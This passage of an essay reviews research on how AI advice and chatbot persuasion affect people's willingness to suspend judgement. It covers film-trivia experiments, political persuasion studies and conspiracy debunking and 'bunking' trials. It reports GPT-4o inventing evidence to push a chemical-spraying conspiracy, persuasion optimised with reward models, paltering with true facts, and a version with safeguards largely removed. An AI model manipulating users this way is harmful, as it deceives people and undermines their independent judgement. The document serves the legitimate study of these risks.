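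Money also made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3 they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from about 11 to 16 per cent. In Study 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, accuracy doubled. Some of them may have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. That seems right, but money did not narrow the gap in withholding between people with and without AI, which was 33 points with money at stake and 30 without. The sums were small, at most 60 cents per person, and larger ones might have more effect.

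### Believing an answer or only typing it

A person can type "grey" without believing that the turtle is grey. If wrong answers carry no penalty, someone who is still undecided might copy the AI's answer because it is more likely to be right than a blank. The AI would then have changed what people wrote, but they would still be suspending judgement. Studies 1a and 1b cannot rule this out, because they neither measured confidence nor penalised wrong guesses.

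The later studies make it unlikely that this is the full explanation. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of about 75, which would be odd for a guess. They also kept answering when wrong answers cost them money. Most of them probably thought the AI's answer was more likely right than wrong. A person can think that and still be undecided, as Ruth is at 0.6, but participants who were only leaning one way would have had little reason to report confidence of about 75.

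The confidence ratings also raise a doubt about the paper's explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less confidence to answer when a fluent answer is at hand. Study 2 fits a simpler account at least as well, in which the threshold stays the same and AI raises people's confidence above it. With money at stake, participants with AI averaged 73.5, far above the 50 at which answering pays. Participants working alone averaged 37.7 and still answered 79 per cent of the questions, so they seem more likely to have answered when their confidence was below 50. Averages can hide variation, though, so separating the two accounts would require comparing how often equally confident people answer with and without AI.

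Telling people how often AI is wrong on such questions should restore some of their doubt if AI has inflated their confidence. If AI has instead lowered how confident they need to be before answering, they might keep answering anyway.

Participants in the five experiments were also never asked what they thought before being offered the AI's answer. In Study 4 the question and the answer appeared together, so many participants may never have been undecided. The experiments are good evidence that an available answer stops people from arriving at "I don't know", but weaker evidence about someone like Ruth, who had left her question open for a month and had a test booked.

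### Search engines had some of these effects earlier

A 2008 experiment on web searching recorded what people thought before they searched. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* reports that, among participants who did not know an answer and then found a wrong one by searching, about 56 per cent were confident or very confident in it. The group was small, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 37 and 72 per cent. Still, some participants went from not knowing to being confident in a wrong answer years before ChatGPT was released.

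Searching the internet also seems to inflate people's confidence in their own knowledge. Matthew Fisher and two colleagues found this in nine experiments published in 2015, and Eliseev and Marsh replicated it in four more in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). In the later experiments, some participants searched for explanations online and others read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their own ability to explain things more highly, so the information alone could not account for the difference.

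Findings differ on whether just having internet access makes people more or less confident in their own knowledge. *Too humble for words* cites a review in which people rated their ability to answer factual questions without the internet more highly when they had access to it. But the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* describes an experiment with about 100 people in which access made participants about 5 per cent more likely to say they did not know an answer. In some conditions they also felt they knew less.

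The Waterloo result looks like the opposite of what the film experiments found, probably because the steps came in a different order. At Waterloo, participants with internet access first said whether they knew the answer and had to look it up if they said no, so saying "I don't know" led them to the answer. In the film experiments, the AI's answer came first, so saying "I don't know" meant turning it down. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that asked users what they thought before answering might leave more room for doubt than one that answered at once, though neither the Waterloo study nor the film experiments tested this.

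Marcoccia and colleagues think chatbots are riskier than search engines, because a search may turn up sources that disagree while a chatbot gives one decisive answer. This is plausible, but they compared AI only with no help. A wrong answer from a search engine or another participant might have discouraged people from saying "I don't know" just as much. Their results therefore show the effect of having an answer available, but not how much of that effect depends on the answer coming from an AI.

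### Whether participants were wrong to trust the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether relying on a source is sensible depends on what a person has reason to think about it. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and nobody told them how they were doing. Many had probably used chatbots that answered factual questions well.

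In July 2026, the researchers tried the questions on three better models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were often right on five of the six questions, but none could identify Monica's car, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. A participant who expected an assistant that accurate would have been right to type its answers under the payment rule. The design shows what people do with a wrong answer they can't check, not that they were careless.

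The paper's better argument rests on its accuracy figures. People with AI got fewer questions right than people without it, so the AI must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. But some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The marking scheme accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle's colour, and someone who had never seen the film might well say green.

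An experiment in which the AI is always wrong also cannot show what people gain by trusting it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used an AI that was right about half the time. In the study, 1,372 people tried to solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way.

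In the first of the three experiments, people working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 points and a loss of about 14. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's overall reliability, access would raise their accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Most people would therefore benefit from asking a good chatbot such questions.

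People with access to the AI's answers reported an average confidence of 77 per cent, against 65 per cent for people working alone, although about half the answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence puzzle by puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. This is some of the best evidence that AI answers leave people more confident than the AI's reliability justifies, and it doesn't depend on the AI always being wrong.

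Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. As evidence, they report that participants who consulted the AI in the first experiment followed it on about 80 per cent of the puzzles where it was wrong. That figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was always the tempting one and many participants would have given it anyway. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to examine it, since a person can think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. The 14-point drop in accuracy better measures the effect of the faulty advice across the whole group.

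In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20 per cent among the others. Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so it isn't clear which made participants more critical. They also didn't count "I don't know" as an outcome, so their results bear more on misplaced confidence than on the willingness to leave a question open.

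### Epistemia

Marcoccia and colleagues relate their results to the broader idea of "epistemia", a word that Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. That study was mostly about how models judge news sites. Six models rated 2,286 sites as reliable or unreliable, and agreed with professional raters on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable ones. Gemini did almost as well with only a site's web address as with the text of its home page, scoring 0.78 instead of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that much of its rating came from what it had learned to associate with the site's name, though a well-read person could rate many newspapers in the same way.

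Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) developed the idea further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describing epistemia as the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because they think a language model has no beliefs that could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They also say that epistemia does not depend on error rates, so it can occur even when every answer is correct.

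Epistemia describes something familiar, but the film experiments are weak evidence for it. If it can occur even when every answer is true, the participants' low scores don't show that it occurred. It would be more informative to record whether participants examined the AI's answers, for instance by timing them or noting whether they consulted other sources. People also accept timetables and pharmacists' instructions without working anything out for themselves, and they are usually right to. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, accepting a chatbot's answers this way is worse because the chatbot has no internal means of testing or withdrawing what it says.

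Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models, unlike people, cannot suspend judgement, because they must always produce some output. But that output can be "I don't know", which they regard as mere wording. For a user deciding whether to leave a question open, it matters more whether those words appear when the model is likely to be wrong.

### People usually give advice too little weight

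The film experiments look surprising compared with earlier research on advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review that found people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when moving halfway would make them more accurate. For example, someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets and hears an adviser say 160 will typically settle on about 120, although 130 would probably be more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports a similar result from a more recent study. Advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have, partly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. They might accept that an adviser generally knew more than they did, but still trust themselves more in a particular case.

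Part of the contrast comes from the type of question. People can revise a numerical estimate partway, such as a third of the way from 100 to 160, which isn't possible when the choice is between a brown turtle and a grey one. In the film experiments, a participant who leaned only slightly towards the AI's answer would type the same word as one who was certain of it.

A more important difference is probably whether people had already formed an opinion. Advice experiments typically ask participants for their own estimate first, which gives them something to defend. Few participants in the film experiments are likely to have had an opinion about the figurehead of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and no one asked them to give one. Researchers could test this explanation by having half the participants type an answer, or "I don't know", before seeing the AI's answer.

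Participants had so few prior beliefs that the AI had almost nothing to agree with, so the film experiments support only the argument about persuasion. They support only part of that argument, because the stored answers were a sentence or two long and included no real reasoning. A bare assertion was enough to make most people answer, but a chatbot would presumably have to offer more to people who already hold a view and have reasons for it.

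## Political persuasion by chatbots and what makes it work

Politics is a harder test of a chatbot's persuasiveness than a question people have no opinion on, because most people already have political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for political positions in conversations with UK adults. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100.

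Other experiments have found effects of a similar size. It is much less clear how many participants were undecided beforehand, or how many had made up their minds by the end.

### How the experiments worked

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. They had 42,357 different participants. The usual sample figure of 76,977 is higher because it includes people once for each experiment they joined.

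Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about a position, and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position, whatever the participant thought of it, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the control group averaged 50 and the others 59, the effect would be 9 points. Because the models argued for a fixed position, the experiments measure persuasion and provide little evidence about sycophancy.

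Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. People who read a 200-word text by GPT-4.5 shifted their views by 6.9 points, and people who talked with the model shifted theirs by 3.6 points more. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared four ways of making a chatbot more persuasive, which they call levers.

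| Lever | Change | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion | Learning from successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (may be chance) |
| Training for persuasion | Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion | Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
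| Prompting | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but the benefit of size was unclear among commercial models, whose developers train them differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

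The most effective training method in a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a reward model. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move, rather than which reply they would prefer. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without access to the largest models could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot.

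The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that campaigners use did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out people's views before offering arguments).

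Personal information, such as the user's age, politics and initial opinion, never added more than a point. An earlier experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had seemed to show a much larger benefit. In 600 short debates, 900 participants argued with either GPT-4 or each other about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers told participants which side to argue, and gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

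When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was 22 per cent and could have been due to chance. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 49 per cent, with an interval from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise. This is compatible with the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found in a far larger sample.

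In the other three conditions, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Making a case for one side may therefore weaken a person's neutrality, even when someone else picked the side at random.

### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the most effective methods of making chatbots more persuasive worked by getting them to make more factual claims. They used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all, and compared a sample of its work with that of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also shifted people's views more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

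The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, and instructions that add claims may change other things too. The estimated correlation is 0.77, but with only eight sets of instructions, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested the explanation more directly by setting AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 12.9. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had found that AI was more persuasive in some earlier comparisons and people were in others, largely depending on context.

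The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only 7. This is what one would expect if the AI persuaded people mainly through information.

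A chatbot's speed may itself make it harder to suspend judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages give people less chance to think of objections. A person who keeps a question open by looking for arguments on the other side, as the Pyrrhonists did, needs time to find them.

The number of claims is also a poor guide to who is right, though the individual claims may be good evidence. A chatbot told to argue for a policy can list 25 points in its favour and, if told to argue against it, could probably list 25 against. Hackenburg and colleagues don't yet know whether people responded to the content of the claims or assumed that a long list meant a strong case. People who relied on the length of the list made a mistake like Ruth's with the agreeing chatbot, because they gave weight to something that would have happened whichever side was right.

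In the 2025 experiments an automated check rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent of the time with other instructions. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, given the combination of levers in each. These moved people 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

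The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to supply more facts includes more unreliable ones. Participants rarely noticed the false claims. In the study with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. But some AI models in that study were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive chatbot need not be inaccurate.

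### What an average shift can hide

Suppose 100 people rate a policy before and after talking to a chatbot, and their average rating rises by 10 points. This could happen if 40 people moved from 50 to 75 and nobody else changed, in which case the chatbot may have led 40 undecided people to take a side. The average would also rise by 10 points if the only change was that 40 opponents moved from 25 to 50, and the chatbot may then have led them to suspend judgement.

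The breakdowns by starting opinion suggest that many people moved toward the middle. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 overall. At that rate, an opponent who started at 30 would finish at about 45, which is closer to neutral. Part of the difference may be because opponents had more room to move.

Others changed sides. In the study with debaters, 48 per cent of initial opponents ended up supporting the position after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But these percentages would count a move from 45 to 55, which may leave someone still undecided, the same as a move from 10 to 90, which replaces one firm opinion with another.

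None of these figures isolates people who began near the midpoint, the most relevant group here. Researchers could count how many of them finished well away from it and compare them with the control group. This measure would be rough, because not everyone at 50 is undecided, though ratings of certainty would help. In two of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used participants' confidence in their opinions to personalise the chatbot's arguments. Asking about confidence again after the conversation would show whether people had become surer as well as more favourable.

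In the second of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI seems mostly to have got supporters to act, so the rise in signatures may not mean that more people made up their minds.

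Most of the change in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore probably settled few participants' minds permanently on a political question. But this average, too, could hide large, lasting changes in a few people. For example, it would be 1.9 if one person in 13 had moved 25 points and stayed there while the rest showed no lasting change.

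### Whether people resist mass persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has long argued that people are hard to persuade. In its introduction to an interview with Mercier, 80,000 Hours summarises his view that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much, and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. They are especially wary of claims that conflict with what they already believe or that come from unfamiliar sources. This wariness can help people keep a question open, but it can also stop them from reconsidering a settled opinion when they should.

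A quiz experiment gives Mercier some support. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. (Others often cite the study as Schoenegger and colleagues, after the first author of an earlier version.) Some participants worked alone. The rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 per cent.

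People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. The figure was 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Claude seems to have misled people about as much as it helped them, but this comparison ignores that people working alone had far more right answers than wrong ones. In net terms, Claude corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right. True answers therefore had an advantage, as Mercier's account would predict, though Claude still misled many people when it argued for the wrong answer.

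Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because participants grew less willing to choose the wrong answers it argued for. This wariness may protect people less in ordinary use, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time in the quiz, and users have fewer chances to notice errors in a chatbot that is usually right. The quiz also had no "undecided" option, so it doesn't measure suspended judgement directly.

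A more practical objection is that participants in these studies were paid to read what real users would ignore. If a campaign's chatbot moves people 10 points but only one voter in 100 talks to it, average opinion moves by a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasion is limited by how much attention people give it. Participants in their 2025 experiments could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, yet they went on for seven on average. People who sign up for paid surveys may be unusually patient, though. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbots persuade voters for $48 to $75 each, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently better at reaching large numbers of people.

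Chatbots may also persuade people less when their opinions are firmer. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. That is well below the average for policy questions in the UK, although the studies differ in other ways.

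Those who take the larger effects seriously reply that past failures of mass persuasion are a poor guide to chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike an advert, can answer the reader's objections. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) suggests that mass persuasion may be so difficult partly because people tend to be moved by strong arguments and not by weak ones. If so, Mercier could be right about people and still underestimate a technology that gives each of them a detailed argument. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, adds that people decide whom to doubt partly from signs such as hesitation and self-interest, which a chatbot's replies seldom show. Maynard's claim is a hypothesis, and the falling compliance in the quiz counts somewhat against it. The effects also go beyond survey answers. In the study with debaters, participants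 could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but the experiments described here all paid their participants. How much chatbots change public opinion will depend heavily on how many people choose to talk to them about politics. Getting people's attention is easier when they bring the question themselves, and Ruth would read an answer about her stomach aches without being paid. However, her chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade her, so it might mention her night shifts, which a chatbot built to persuade, like a campaign's, would leave out.

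## Conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

A persuasive chatbot can also make people less sure of what they already believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that talking with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is the best evidence against the claim that persuasive AI makes people less willing to suspend judgement, because the conversations made people less certain about questions they had considered settled.

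However, a later study by some of the same researchers found that chatbots could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could weaken it. If so, people may have less reason to trust a convincing argument, whichever side it supports.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had been too general to address each believer's own evidence. Psychologists have often explained these beliefs differently, as meeting a need, such as the need to feel in control or unique, and if that were the whole explanation, facts would make little difference.

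Researchers asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. GPT-4 Turbo then received each remaining participant's reasons and rating, and tried to talk them out of the belief over three exchanges. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

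In the original paper's first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a correction with their data in September, which covers 2,044 people and still shows a drop in belief of about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy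 theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks secure.

### Doubt, disbelief and weaker belief

In the first experiment, before the correction, 27.4 per cent of the people who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The paper describes them as having become uncertain. But 50 on the scale meant "uncertain", so a person who ended at 10 had gone from believing the theory to disbelieving it. Someone who went from 90 to 55 may have come closer to suspending judgement but isn't counted in the 27.4 per cent.

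Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran the conversations again with GPT-4 and then with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23.1 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group and 16.5 per cent with GPT-4. Most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Someone at 66 may be undecided, as Ruth was at 0.6, or may still believe the theory, but less firmly.

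Suspending judgement is also a mistake for many of these theories. The evidence that people landed on the moon is overwhelming, so someone whose belief that the landing was faked falls from 80 to 50 has improved but still gives the theory too much credit. Suspending judgement makes more sense just after an event, while evidence is still coming in. Uko reports that chatbots can also counter theories at this stage (*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 2026). A good chatbot would then have to separate theories the evidence already rules out from questions nobody can answer yet.

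*Just the Facts* also tested why the conversations worked, by changing one feature at a time in the GPT-4 experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
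| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Facts mattered most, as they did in political persuasion. But the shorter conversations contained about a third fewer claims and seem to have worked at least nearly as well, so adding claims doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive.

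Participants therefore seem to have changed their minds mainly because they received relevant evidence, which is how people ought to come to doubt a belief. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was larger among people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, which covers whether evidence should count against one's beliefs. Participants completed it about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have affected their answers.

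The results provide little evidence about the effects of agreeable chatbots, because the researchers had told the AI to disagree. Without that instruction, a sycophantic chatbot might have supported the same theory, as chatbots have done in some users' delusional conversations.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* in its January version), tested whether AI could strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, so these experiments cover only undecided people, whereas the political experiments also included people with firmer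 views.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued either against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In the first three experiments the AI was a version of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards largely removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
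| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbot strengthened and weakened beliefs by amounts that did not differ significantly. Participants in the first experiment started with an average belief of 55, so they ended at about 69 when the chatbot argued for the conspiracy and about 43 when it argued against it. Both averages are within the range the researchers had treated as uncertain, so many participants may have remained undecided.

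Others clearly did not. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group and 7 per cent in the bunking group moved at least 40 points in the direction the AI argued for. A 40-point move would take someone who started at 55 to 15 or 95. One participant in the second experiment rated the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49, then at 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

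These results support the persuasion argument, since a chatbot made some undecided people nearly certain of a claim whose evidence it had invented. But debunking led people to decide more often than bunking did, and an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. Many of the people who stopped being undecided had therefore moved towards the right answer.

In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative when it supported the theory, and their trust in AI also rose more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest this may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI affirmed their judgement when it supported the theory and challenged it when it debunked the theory. It is therefore hard to separate persuasion from agreement, even when the user is undecided.

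### Safeguards and corrections

Even with OpenAI's safeguards, the standard version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. GPT-5.2 almost always refused, which suggests that developers can prevent much of this behaviour.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. It reduced the share of plainly false claims in the bunking conversations from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and the effect on belief by about two thirds. In the January version, the researchers reported that the model failed to argue properly for the theory in about 15 per cent of these conversations. It often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it listed accurate facts.

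With the accuracy instruction, the increase was still 4.6 points. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. The instruction also protects people only if the company running the chatbot chooses to include it.

After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had reached 99 on the chemicals theory ended at 10. New conspiracy beliefs can apparently be fragile when people are corrected immediately and told they were deceived, but outside an experiment they may get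 neither the
 correction nor the admission.

### How much a convincing argument proves

If an AI can convince people of a claim about as easily as of its opposite, its success in convincing someone is poor evidence that the claim is true. In the first bunking experiment, the AI moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more when it was debunking, and 7 per cent when it was bunking. A participant who noticed a shift that large, and knew that the AI's side had been chosen at random, could roughly estimate the odds that it was debunking at 16 to 7, a probability of about 70 per cent.

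Being thoroughly convinced was still some evidence that a belief was true, because the debunking side was nearly always accurate. But someone the AI had moved to 95 would feel far more certain than the method of persuasion justified. Smaller shifts were more common after bunking, so they were not evidence of truth.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, makes a more general argument of this kind. It concerns what philosophers call undercutting defeat, which occurs when someone learns that their evidence doesn't support their belief in the way they had thought. Suppose Ruth's breath test indicates that milk is causing her stomach aches, but the clinic then tells her that the machine gave everyone the same result that week. She has learned nothing to suggest that milk is harmless, but the test no longer gives her a reason to blame it, so she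 should go back to about 0.6 and leave the question open again. Rebutting defeat would occur if a second, working test came back negative, because that would be evidence against milk as the cause.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and argues that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. People now treat a convincing argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. If AI fills the world with convincing arguments for false conclusions, the article argues, that sign will become unreliable, and people will lose some of their warrant (roughly, justification) for beliefs they formed through argument. They should then suspend judgement more often on questions where they have little other evidence.

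The first prediction looks more plausible than it did a few years ago, because AI has out-persuaded elite debaters in a contest that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran. Whether the second comes true depends partly on what developers do, as GPT-5.2's refusals show.

Even if both are right, the doubt applies mainly to arguments that people have to take on trust. Someone who can follow every step of a mathematical proof doesn't need to know who wrote it. But arguments about medicine or tax usually rely on facts that the listener can't easily check, so the doubt is much more serious there.

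Distrusting arguments also doesn't always lead people to suspend judgement. Someone who rates their belief in a conspiracy theory at 80 and dismisses everything a chatbot writes will still rate it at 80. To be consistent, they would also have to distrust the videos and articles that convinced them. But people may well doubt only the arguments they dislike, and *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* itself warns that persuasive AI could make such motivated reasoning worse.

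### Whether people discount AI's arguments

In the conspiracy experiments, people showed little sign of responding to persuasive AI by suspending judgement more often. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The true reduction could plausibly be as large as 6 points, more than half the standard effect. In the bunking experiments, trust in AI rose after conversations in which the AI had often misled people.

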